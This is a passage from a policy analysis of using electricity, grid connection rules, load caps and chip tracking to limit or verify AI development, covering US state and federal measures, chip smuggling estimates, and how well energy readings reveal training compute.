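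PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the country, proposed a tougher condition that would have let it cut the supply of large customers that had not brought matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, saying that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

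PJM has since proposed to study new loads and new power plants in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators proposed rules on flexible loads and on customers that bring their own generating capacity. FERC's October decision suggests that the federal government would need the states' cooperation or a new law to hold AI back through connection rules.

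### Caps on load

A cap limits the power that a site or group of sites may draw. Many of the measures that passed in November cap individual sites, typically at 25 megawatts. In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78% of voters backed such a cap, which blocked Amazon's planned $2 billion data centre, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping From Angry and Organized*.

A contract can also cap how much power a site draws from the grid. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer new services to customers located beside a power plant. Under one of them, the customer pays for a fixed number of megawatts from the grid and may not draw more, as Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains. But the cap doesn't apply to power from the neighbouring plant, so the site can also use as much as that plant supplies.

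A cap also needs enforcement. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants local governments to penalise data centres that exceed the load in their "will serve" letter, an electricity company's written commitment to supply a site. It notes that Phoenix, Arizona, requires these letters but has no way to check that sites comply once they are running.

Even a strict cap on each site leaves room for a lot of AI. The table shows how long Grok 4's 310-gigawatt-hour training run would take at sites that stay just below the thresholds in these rules, using the same kind of chips:

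| Power | Where the threshold applies | H100s it could run | Time to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | New York's bill | 16,000 | 21 months |
| 25 MW | Ohio towns such as Sunbury | 20,000 | 17 months |
| 50 MW | New York's executive order | 40,000 | 8½ months |
| 75 MW | Texas's SB 6 | 60,000 | Under 6 months |

Newer chips would shorten these times, and a developer could split a run across several sites. A 25-megawatt limit would still seriously hinder a company that wants to train a model much larger than Grok 4 in a few months.

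A cap on the total load of all AI data centres in a country would be harder to avoid. The government would set the cap in gigawatts, divide it among operators, perhaps by auctioning permits, and meter each site. None of the measures described here does this, although the Sanders bill would have a similar effect by freezing construction. Because chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, the government would have to lower the cap by about 29% a year to keep total computing constant.

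### Emergency disconnection

Grid operators already cut off customers when there is too little electricity, to prevent a wider blackout. This is called load shedding. SB 6 requires Texas electricity companies to prepare for load shedding with large new customers, and to install any necessary equipment before connecting the site. The rule covers customers that connect to high-voltage transmission lines after 31 December 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

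The law gives ERCOT another power over large sites whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all its other tools, it can have these sites ordered to run their generators or reduce their load. A voluntary programme also pays customers of 75 megawatts or more to cut their use, with at least 24 hours' notice.

SB 6 shows that a government can require a data centre to have equipment for disconnecting it installed before it opens, when the developer has the strongest reason to agree. But the law lets Texas disconnect data centres only to protect the grid. It gives nobody the right to do so because an AI system has become dangerous.

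A shut-off for AI would also have to work differently from one meant to protect the grid. A grid operator only needs the site to stop drawing power from the grid, so the chips can keep running on diesel. In an AI emergency, officials would have to stop the generators and batteries as well, and might have to send someone to the site to confirm that they were off. They would also need to know which sites were running the dangerous system, since a company can run copies of a model in many places.

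The power to order a shutdown would need limits. Disconnecting a campus interrupts service for every customer who uses it, including hospitals or banks that rent computing there. A law would have to specify who can give the order, what evidence they need, and how soon the operator could appeal. Operators would also need time to plan a safe shutdown, because the sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand can disturb the grid. SB 6 already directs electricity companies to coordinate with customers where feasible.

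### Who supports the limits, and why

Most supporters of these measures have concerns other than advanced AI. Hochul said that data centres threaten to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). Abbott cited affordable energy, a reliable grid and water as reasons for his pause. He also praised the economic opportunity from "our national leadership in technological innovation", as Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports.

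Voters often have similar reasons. An organiser in northern Florida told reporters people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from xAI's data centre. In a March Gallup poll cited by Slade and colleagues, 70% of Americans disapproved of data centres, and 72% of respondents mentioned the environment or quality of life.

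The federal bill is the clearest attempt to slow AI itself. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It also cites a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". But most of its conditions for new data centres concern utility bills, the environment, local consent and jobs.

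This broad coalition makes restrictions politically possible, but it may split. A household that worries about its bills may not object to a data centre that pays for its own power plant. Someone who worries about pollution may accept one that runs on nuclear power. In both cases AI could grow as fast as before. National Law Review suggests that developers who fund their own infrastructure or generate power on site may be well placed to respond to the new local limits.

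The industry can also use a review to win approval. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the Texas audit could "showcase the good actors", according to WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). A pause that others wanted for different reasons can still help people who want slower AI, because it gives legislators time to write AI rules. But those allies may stop supporting the pause once electricity bills and pollution are under control.

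### Do the limits hit all computing alike?

Critics object that a limit on electricity restricts useful and harmful computing alike. In *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, a report from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar and Pasricha (2026) call bans and caps blunt responses that target "scale rather than impact". They argue that electricity use is a problem only if it causes a particular harm, such as higher bills or a less reliable grid, and that governments should address that harm directly.

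Omaar and Pasricha's best example is household bills. In some regions, electricity companies pay generators in advance based on forecast demand, so bills can rise before anyone has built a data centre. In others, generators earn money only for the electricity they deliver, and similar growth in demand has not caused the same jump in prices. Omaar and Pasricha conclude that electricity market rules are to blame. If so, better rules could remove one of the most popular reasons for a moratorium.

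Supporters reply that the thresholds spare most data centres. According to a New York State Senate page on the stricter state bill, most centres don't strain the grid the way the very largest do. Hochul's order also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The Sanders bill's test of 20 kilowatts per rack picks out AI fairly well, since typical racks in the Uptime Institute's survey averaged 11 kilowatts or less.

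The thresholds still cover some computing that has little to do with advanced AI. New York's order applies to a 50-megawatt site that only stores files or streams video. The Sanders bill has no exemption for science, so it would probably block upgrades to El Capitan, a liquid-cooled government supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons and draws about 30 megawatts. None of these tests can distinguish chips that train a dangerous model from identical chips that help design a drug.

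How much the harm to other computing matters depends on the reason for limiting power. Omaar and Pasricha suspect that complaints about electricity use are often a proxy for doubts about the scale or pace of AI. People who think AI is growing too fast to be safe may accept some harm to other computing in order to slow it. People who only want lower electricity bills have much less reason to accept that harm.

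## The case for governing chips or harmful effects instead of electricity

Electricity limits restrict useful and harmful computing alike, so some critics want governments to control AI chips instead. Others would regulate only the damage that data centres cause, such as higher bills or an unstable grid. People who want to control chips mostly hope to supervise or slow AI, while many who would regulate only the damage want AI to grow faster.

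### Four tests for a resource

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can govern AI through computing power because computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. The paper rates computing power high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and skilled people lower on each. It does not rate electricity, but electricity can be judged on the same properties.

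A resource is detectable if an outsider can find large amounts of it. Electricity is fairly detectable, which is one reason chips are too. Sastry and colleagues' evidence that chips are detectable is mostly about the sites that hold them, which can cover several football fields and need heavy cooling and dozens of megawatts. The chips alone are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, point out that 100 H100s and their cooling fit into a 12-metre container. But a large shipment of AI chips is clearer evidence of AI than a large electricity load, which may belong to a smelter. Electricity also reveals chips only while they have power, so a state could keep thousands of them in a warehouse without any sign on the grid, although sales records might still show that it had bought them.

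A resource is excludable if whoever controls it can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because a developer must possess them or rent time on them, whereas an algorithm is very hard to control once someone has published it. Electricity is excludable too, since a utility can refuse or cut off a connection, but that affects every customer at the site. A cloud company can shut out one customer and keep serving the rest. A data centre's operator may also generate its own power. Omaar and Pasricha cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that self-generation could meet up to 30% of data centres' new demand by 2030, up from less than 5% in 2023.

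Chips and electricity are both easy to quantify, but a chip count is easier to convert into computing capacity. An inspector who counts 10,000 H100s knows that they can perform at most about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take them at least 28 hours, however good the operator's software is. A power reading is just as precise, but the amount of computing it represents depends on the chips. Colossus 2, for example, has about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt than New Carlisle. However, a power meter can show whether the chips were busy, which a chip count can't.

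Electricity fails the test of having a concentrated supply chain. Nearly every country has power plants, and a company can buy gas turbines, solar panels or diesel generators from many suppliers. No small group of firms could withhold electricity from AI developers worldwide.

### A handful of factories

A few firms do have that kind of control over AI chips. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPUs.

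Nvidia's share of all AI chips is smaller, because some technology companies design their own. Google's TPUs alone have the computing capacity of almost 4 million H100s, about a fifth of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But the same factories make the rival chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers the four leading US designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC makes their processors and joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply.

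Memory and packaging are probably better points of control than processors. In the second half of 2025 the four designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and they take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging. They used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers, which also go into phones and personal computers. A limit on memory or packaging would therefore affect little besides AI, and no limit on electricity could be as selective.

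Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Governments would block most transfers elsewhere and halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. They expect this to be technically sufficient today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Their analysis leaves out serious legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. The system would give great power to the few governments that host the factories, and other states would have a reason to build their own. After official exports of Nvidia chips to China paused, Huawei became China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

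Buyers can also stock up on chips before a rule takes effect. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls largely closed that market. Electricity is much harder to store, so a limit on it works at once.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as one group, own another 1.12 million, and smaller or unknown owners have the remaining 3.36 million. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI says Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the total.

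Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The US government could therefore learn where most of the world's AI chips are by asking five American companies.

The tracing is inexact because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Analysts estimate how much each company buys, and Epoch AI adjusts those estimates using the companies' capital spending. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an error that had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a more thorough search to leave about the same number unaccounted for, so the missing chips are hard to distinguish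 from errors in the estimate.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Customs records help locate chips, but only by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

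### Following chips after the sale

US export controls show how hard it is to track chips that change hands. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two others. The first, about 530,000, starts from public allegations covering almost 300,000 and adjusts for undetected smuggling, the share of which Epoch AI had to guess. The second, about 700,000, is based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells.

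Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, thinks its count from public records almost certainly understates the number of diverted chips.

Supporters of energy monitoring can reply that smuggled chips still need electricity. Epoch AI's estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. Epoch AI also estimates that H100 and B200 servers use 1.5 to 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per chip, so the smuggled chips would need roughly 700 to 970 megawatts if they all ran. That is almost as much as New Carlisle, but the chips are probably scattered. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and 300 H100s need only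 about 440 kilowatts. The United States also can't read Chinese electricity meters without an agreement. Energy monitoring would therefore help most within a regulator's own country, under a treaty, or when a buyer gathers many smuggled chips in one place.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to monitor the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill. One of the related bills, the Match Act, would press US allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional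 push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

This kind of tracking depends on the chipmaker, and a rival state may not trust that company. US law can't make Huawei track the chips it sells in China, whereas an electricity meter works with any company's chips. But neither a chip's location nor its power use shows who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so a regulator would need the cloud provider's customer records to identify those companies.

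### Regulating the damage

Omaar and Pasricha, who regard electricity use as a problem only where it causes a particular harm, cite an IEA projection that data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Electric transport and air conditioning will each add more. A global share says little about local strain, however, since data centres already use over a quarter of Virginia's electricity. Omaar and Pasricha would deal with that strain through separate rules for each kind of harm:

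| Harm | Cause they identify | Remedy they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Higher household bills | Market rules that charge for forecast demand | Price signals that lead data centres to use less at peak times |
| A less reliable grid | Rapid swings in the power that AI sites draw | Standards for smoothing the load, with better connection terms for sites that meet them |
| Water shortages | Withdrawals in dry regions | Standard water accounts and incentives for cooling that uses less water |

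The same reasoning would treat pollution from on-site generators as a matter for emission limits, however much power the generators produce.

The evidence on bills comes from comparing PJM, which pays power plants in advance based on forecast demand, with Texas, which doesn't. Data centres are growing fast in both. In the 2025–26 cycle PJM's advance payments rose more than ninefold, which SemiAnalysis estimates will add $25 to $30 to the average household's monthly bill. It expects no comparable jump in Texas. The comparison shows that market rules affect when and how much households pay. But data centres also contributed to the increase by helping to raise PJM's demand forecasts, and prices in Texas will also rise if demand outgrows supply.

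Rules on effects would still require measurement. A regulator needs readings at least every hour to check that a site cuts its load at peak times, and every second or faster to check that it smooths rapid swings. The faster rate is about what a verifier would need to identify what the chips are doing. Smoothing can also conflict with verification, because batteries that smooth the load for the grid would hide some of its pattern from a meter outside the building.

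### Governments that want more power for AI

The US federal government wants the electricity supply to grow faster, partly to power AI. In late 2025 the Department of Energy launched its Speed to Power initiative to speed up multi-gigawatt energy projects for AI and rebuilding industry. The government's AI Action Plan calls for better use of the existing grid and new ways to manage large customers' demand at critical times. Omaar and Pasricha support these aims but want stronger incentives. They would tie part of grid operators' income to how quickly they study connection requests, and make federal tax credits for energy projects depend on using automated applications where available.

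The case for abundant power rests mainly on economic competition. Omaar and Pasricha point to Ireland, where the grid operator has held back new data centres because it fears instability. In 2024 it warned of a possible "mass exodus" if connection agreements remained stalled, and Amazon has paused further investment there. This supports the claim that scarce electricity drives data centres away, but it doesn't show that scarcity in one country slows AI worldwide, since Amazon can build elsewhere.

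A government can speed up the construction of data centres and still monitor them. In the US, the EIA has proposed its mandatory survey of data centres while FERC pushes grid operators to connect them faster. Abundant power conflicts much more directly with attempts to slow AI by limiting electricity than with monitoring.

### When the harm comes from the AI itself

Higher electricity bills and unstable grids are visible, and regulators can usually correct them afterwards, but some harms from advanced AI may be irreversible and noticed too late. In most industries, the law regulates how people use a product or makes the manufacturer pay for damage. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules for AI too, but argue that these rules alone can't prevent the worst harms.

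Regulators would struggle to find every copy of a model. Running a single copy took perhaps a few dozen chips in 2024, and criminals or foreign states could steal a model and run it where regulators couldn't reach it. A few dozen H100s draw about 50 kilowatts, too little for their electricity use to reveal them. Even a small deployment can do enormous damage, for example if someone uses a model to design a pathogen and shares the design. A model could also do harm inside the company that developed it, before any customer had used it.

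Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments also need to supervise development, and that computing power is probably the most practical way to track it. This argument is convincing if some models are dangerous enough that waiting for evidence of harm would be reckless. Someone who expects AI's harms to be gradual and correctable has less reason to accept controls on chips or electricity.

### Energy as one layer among several

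Most plans for verifying AI agreements use chips and electricity together. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and these are some of the measures they found:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Tracking chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Monitoring electricity use to find hidden sites | 5 |

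All eight would track chips through a register, production, or both. The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues also proposes power meters at known sites, though it isn't among the five in the last row.

Epoch AI's work shows how power data and chip counts can support each other. In 2025 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, told investors how many megawatts it had in operation but not how many chips. Epoch AI divided the 490 megawatts that CoreWeave added that year by the estimated power per chip to get about 247,000 new chips. A regulator could use the same calculation to check a chip register. If an operator had registered 10,000 H100s, their IT power should be no more than about 15 megawatts. A reading of 30 megawatts would suggest undeclared equipment.

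Omaar and Pasricha's proposal could also help. They want two US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy, to develop standard measures of the energy AI systems use per unit of work. They intend the measures to show whether rising consumption reflects waste or more output, but a verifier could also use them to estimate how much work AI systems could have done with a given amount of electricity.

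The usefulness of each kind of evidence depends on the size of the sites an agreement covers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring and satellite images to become much less useful below about 10 megawatts, whereas tracking new chips from the factory still works for small clusters. Under a limit as low as 16 H100s, a government would have to rely mainly on chip records that it started keeping before the chips were sold.

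## Does electricity use show how much computing was done?

Most proposed limits on AI training are set in floating-point operations (FLOP). To check such a limit with an electricity meter, which measures energy, a verifier has to know how many operations the chips perform per joule. That number depends on the chip, the software and the type of arithmetic, so the same meter reading can fit very different amounts of computing.

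### From joules to operations

Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose it also accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of the site's power, including its share of the server, network and cooling. It then performs about 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, or 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site that draws 100 megawatts would finish it in about 41 days.

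Both assumptions are realistic. Patel and Nishball report in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) that Meta reached 41% of rated speed when it trained Llama 3 405B. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power drawn by a server with eight H100s, which the manufacturer rates at 10.2 kilowatts. It drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model, or 0.99 kilowatts per chip. The 1.4 kilowatts in the example is the rated power per chip plus 10% for cooling and other overhead. The measured figure is lower, but it leaves out the cooling plant, storage and the network between servers.

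Patel and Nishball's own estimates provide a check. They estimate that 128 H100s used 3.63 joules per token (a word or part of a word) when training a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so this also works out at 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule. The match is partly luck. Those chips ran at 54% of their rated speed, and the estimate implies that they used about 1.85 kilowatts each. Both figures are about a third higher than in the example, so the differences largely cancel.

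The ratio from the example fits Grok 4 less well. Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 310 GWh imply 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule. Applying the example's ratio to the electricity figure alone would give 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than a third below Epoch AI's estimate.

A newer chip changes the answer much more. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin accelerators, which makes 2.5 kilowatts each. If they also reach 40% of their rated speed, the same run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP looks like this:

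| Chip and arithmetic | FLOP per joule | Energy needed | Time at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 97 GWh | 41 days |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 6.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 43 GWh | 18 days |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 9.9 GWh | 4 days |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 5.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 5.0 GWh | 2 days |

The energy needed falls by a factor of almost 20 between the first row and the last. The last row is probably too optimistic, because chips rarely get the full benefit of 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of training speeds, includes one model that trained only 4% faster in 4-bit than in 8-bit arithmetic on a GB300, a chip from the generation before Rubin.

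The speed also depends on the model. In 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 performed between 748 and 1,635 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip on the models that NVIDIA lists. A verifier that knew the chip and the number format but not the model could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

Better software changes how much computing the same hardware does with a given amount of electricity. Patel and Nishball report that software updates during 2024 raised the speed of H100s on the GPT-3 test from 34% to 54% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If the power stayed the same, the energy needed for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP fell from about 153 to 96 GWh in a year. NVIDIA reported 606 trillion FLOP per second for the GB200 in an earlier test on DeepSeek-V3 and now lists 1,276 trillion. Most of that improvement probably came from software and settings too.

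### Why the energy of one operation varies

Engineers describe a chip's power with a standard formula:

P = αCV<sup>2</sup>f + P<sub>static</sub>

Here C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits (the charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. The activity factor α is the share of the capacitance that switches in a cycle. P<sub>static</sub> is the power the chip draws whether or not it is calculating, mainly because current leaks through its transistors.

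If the chip completes N operations in each cycle, it performs N × f operations per second. Dividing the first term of the formula by this rate gives the energy of one operation:

energy per operation = αCV<sup>2</sup> ÷ N

The clock frequency cancels out, so running a chip faster does not in itself make each operation use more energy. But a higher frequency usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage.

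Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100. They had the chip multiply large grids of numbers in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location:

| What changes | Largest effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.9 times |
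| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 times |
| Voltage (assumed, not measured) | About 1.5 times |

The number format matters most because a circuit that multiplies long numbers has many more parts than one that multiplies short ones. The chip can also complete more operations in each cycle when the numbers are short. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit.

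Data values affect energy use because a circuit uses most of its energy when a bit changes between 0 and 1. A calculation that flips many bits therefore takes more energy than one that flips few, even if both have the same number of operations. The location of the data made little difference in this test, but Kimpson and colleagues expect it to matter more in programs that fetch more data for each operation. Reading from memory outside the processor takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from memory inside it.

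The researchers could not control the voltage on the computer they used, so the figure of 1.5 comes from general device physics. Chips typically vary their voltage by about 10% in either direction, and (1.1 ÷ 0.9)<sup>2</sup> is roughly 1.5.

Across all the combinations, one operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. Within 16-bit arithmetic, the range was only 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A verifier that could confirm the number format would remove most of the uncertainty about the chip's own energy use per operation.

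The static part of the formula is another complication, because a computer uses power even when it is idle or half-idle. The server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, almost a quarter of what it drew while training the language model. If the chips spend much of their time waiting, this static power raises the energy used per useful operation.

Latif and colleagues also trained an image classifier twice, with the same data and the same number of passes through it. They changed only the batch size, which is the number of images the server processes before it adjusts the model. With batches of 512 images, the run took almost 27 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With batches of 4,096, it took just over 5 hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. The second run drew a third more power, but it kept the chips so much busier that the job needed only a quarter of the energy.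 A verifier that treated energy as proportional to computing would wrongly conclude that the first run did four times as much computing.

### What a verifier can conclude from the energy

Energy data is more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving that one took place. Even if Rubin chips could run at their full rated speed in 4-bit arithmetic, performing 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, they would need about 2 GWh for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A site drawing 1 megawatt would take at least 83 days to use that much. A site with these chips that used far less electricity almost certainly did not complete such a run. A regulator could use this calculation to exempt small sites from closer checks, but would have to repeat it whenever a more efficient chip came out.

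A high reading is harder to interpret because a meter at the site boundary measures the whole site's electricity use, while a compute threshold usually applies to a single model. Most of a developer's research computing goes to experiments and unreleased models, so a company could use 400 GWh on research without any single run reaching the 97 GWh in the H100 example. A verifier who saw such a reading would have reason to ask how the company divided the computing among its projects.

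Kimpson and colleagues find that energy readings alone put only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing an A100 chip could have done. The readings could not rule out an amount larger than the chip's full capacity for the declared type of work. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under conditions it observes, the uncertainty falls to about 6% of capacity in the best case.

The first result may be too pessimistic, because it combines several worst-case values that might not occur together. But the study tested individual chips and assumed that the meter was perfect and that someone had separately confirmed that the declared work took place. A large site has thousands of servers, and equipment such as fans and network switches adds uncertainty, so 6% could be hard to reach there.

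Whether 6% is good enough depends on the limit. At full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 30 days, and 6% of that is 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. This is well below a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but above the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Energy readings combined with re-running could therefore be enough to check compliance with the higher limit at a site of this size, but checking compliance with the treaty's limit would require other evidence as well.

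### Does computing track capability?

Regulators count computing to estimate how capable, and possibly how dangerous, a model could be. All else being equal, more computing generally makes a model more capable. But chips and training methods keep improving, so the energy and computing needed to reach a given level of capability keep falling.

Chips improve more slowly, with computing per watt rising by only 30–40% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that computing per watt in the leading AI supercomputers rose 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 43%. Almost all of this came from new chips. Better cooling and power supply contributed less than 5% a year, because the best sites had little overhead left to cut.

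Google has also raised the computing per watt of its TPUs in each of five generations, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). The comparison uses peak speed and rated power, so the gain in everyday work may differ. The paper explains that designers now care more about performance per watt than performance per dollar because electricity for new data centres has become so hard to obtain. The trend is therefore likely to continue.

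The cost of using AI of a given capability falls much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

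The cost of reaching a given score falls faster on some tests than on others, and it falls fastest soon after a model first reaches that score. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. For any given score, the rate is 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study that found a wider spread, from 3.2-fold to 24.5-fold a year, on two mathematics tests.

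Prices also reflect profit margins and discounts, so they are an imperfect guide to energy use. But the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, which suggests most of the fall in price reflects real energy savings.

These figures describe the cost of running finished models, which is a bigger problem for anyone setting training thresholds. Ostrovsky writes that the money and energy needed to train a model of a given capability are also falling rapidly, but gives no rate. Training costs may well be falling more slowly than running costs. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, so the small model's low running cost doesn't show that they could have built it without first training the large one.

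A reasoning model can also solve harder problems, without any further training, by working longer on each question. A limit on training doesn't cover that extra computing. Even for inference, FLOP is an incomplete measure, because memory and the connections between chips also limit how fast agents can work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index from November 2026 that accounts for both.

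### How fixed thresholds age

Suppose a government sets an energy threshold of 97 GWh, the amount that H100s need for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If computing per watt rises by 30–40% a year, the same energy will be enough for 2.2 to 2.7 times as much computing after three years. As with a cap on load, the government would have to keep lowering the threshold for it to remain equivalent to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

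The calculation for capability is rougher. The table shows how much more work of a given quality a fixed amount of energy or computing would allow after three years if energy per task fell as fast as price. The figures for computing exclude improvements in chips.

| Yearly fall in cost | With the same energy | With the same computing |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold, the average | About 2,200 times | About 800–1,000 times |
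| 4.7-fold, the rate after two years | About 100 times | About 40–50 times |

A compute threshold therefore lasts longer than an energy threshold, but only by a factor of two to three over three years. Both age mostly because models and software improve. The true figures for training are probably smaller than those in the table, because they depend on how many resources training uses, which nobody measures this way.

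New number formats can make an energy threshold become outdated sooner than the yearly trend suggests. With Rubin chips running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their rated speed, 97 GWh would already be enough for nearly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That is about twice the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and about ten times the amount the threshold corresponded to on H100s.

Existing laws use compute thresholds. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The draft treaty's limits are much lower. Converted into energy with the same assumptions as before, the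 thresholds are:

| Threshold | Rule | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Former US order, California law | 97 GWh | 9.9 GWh |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | 9.7 GWh | 990 MWh |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Draft treaty, ban | 970 MWh | 99 MWh |
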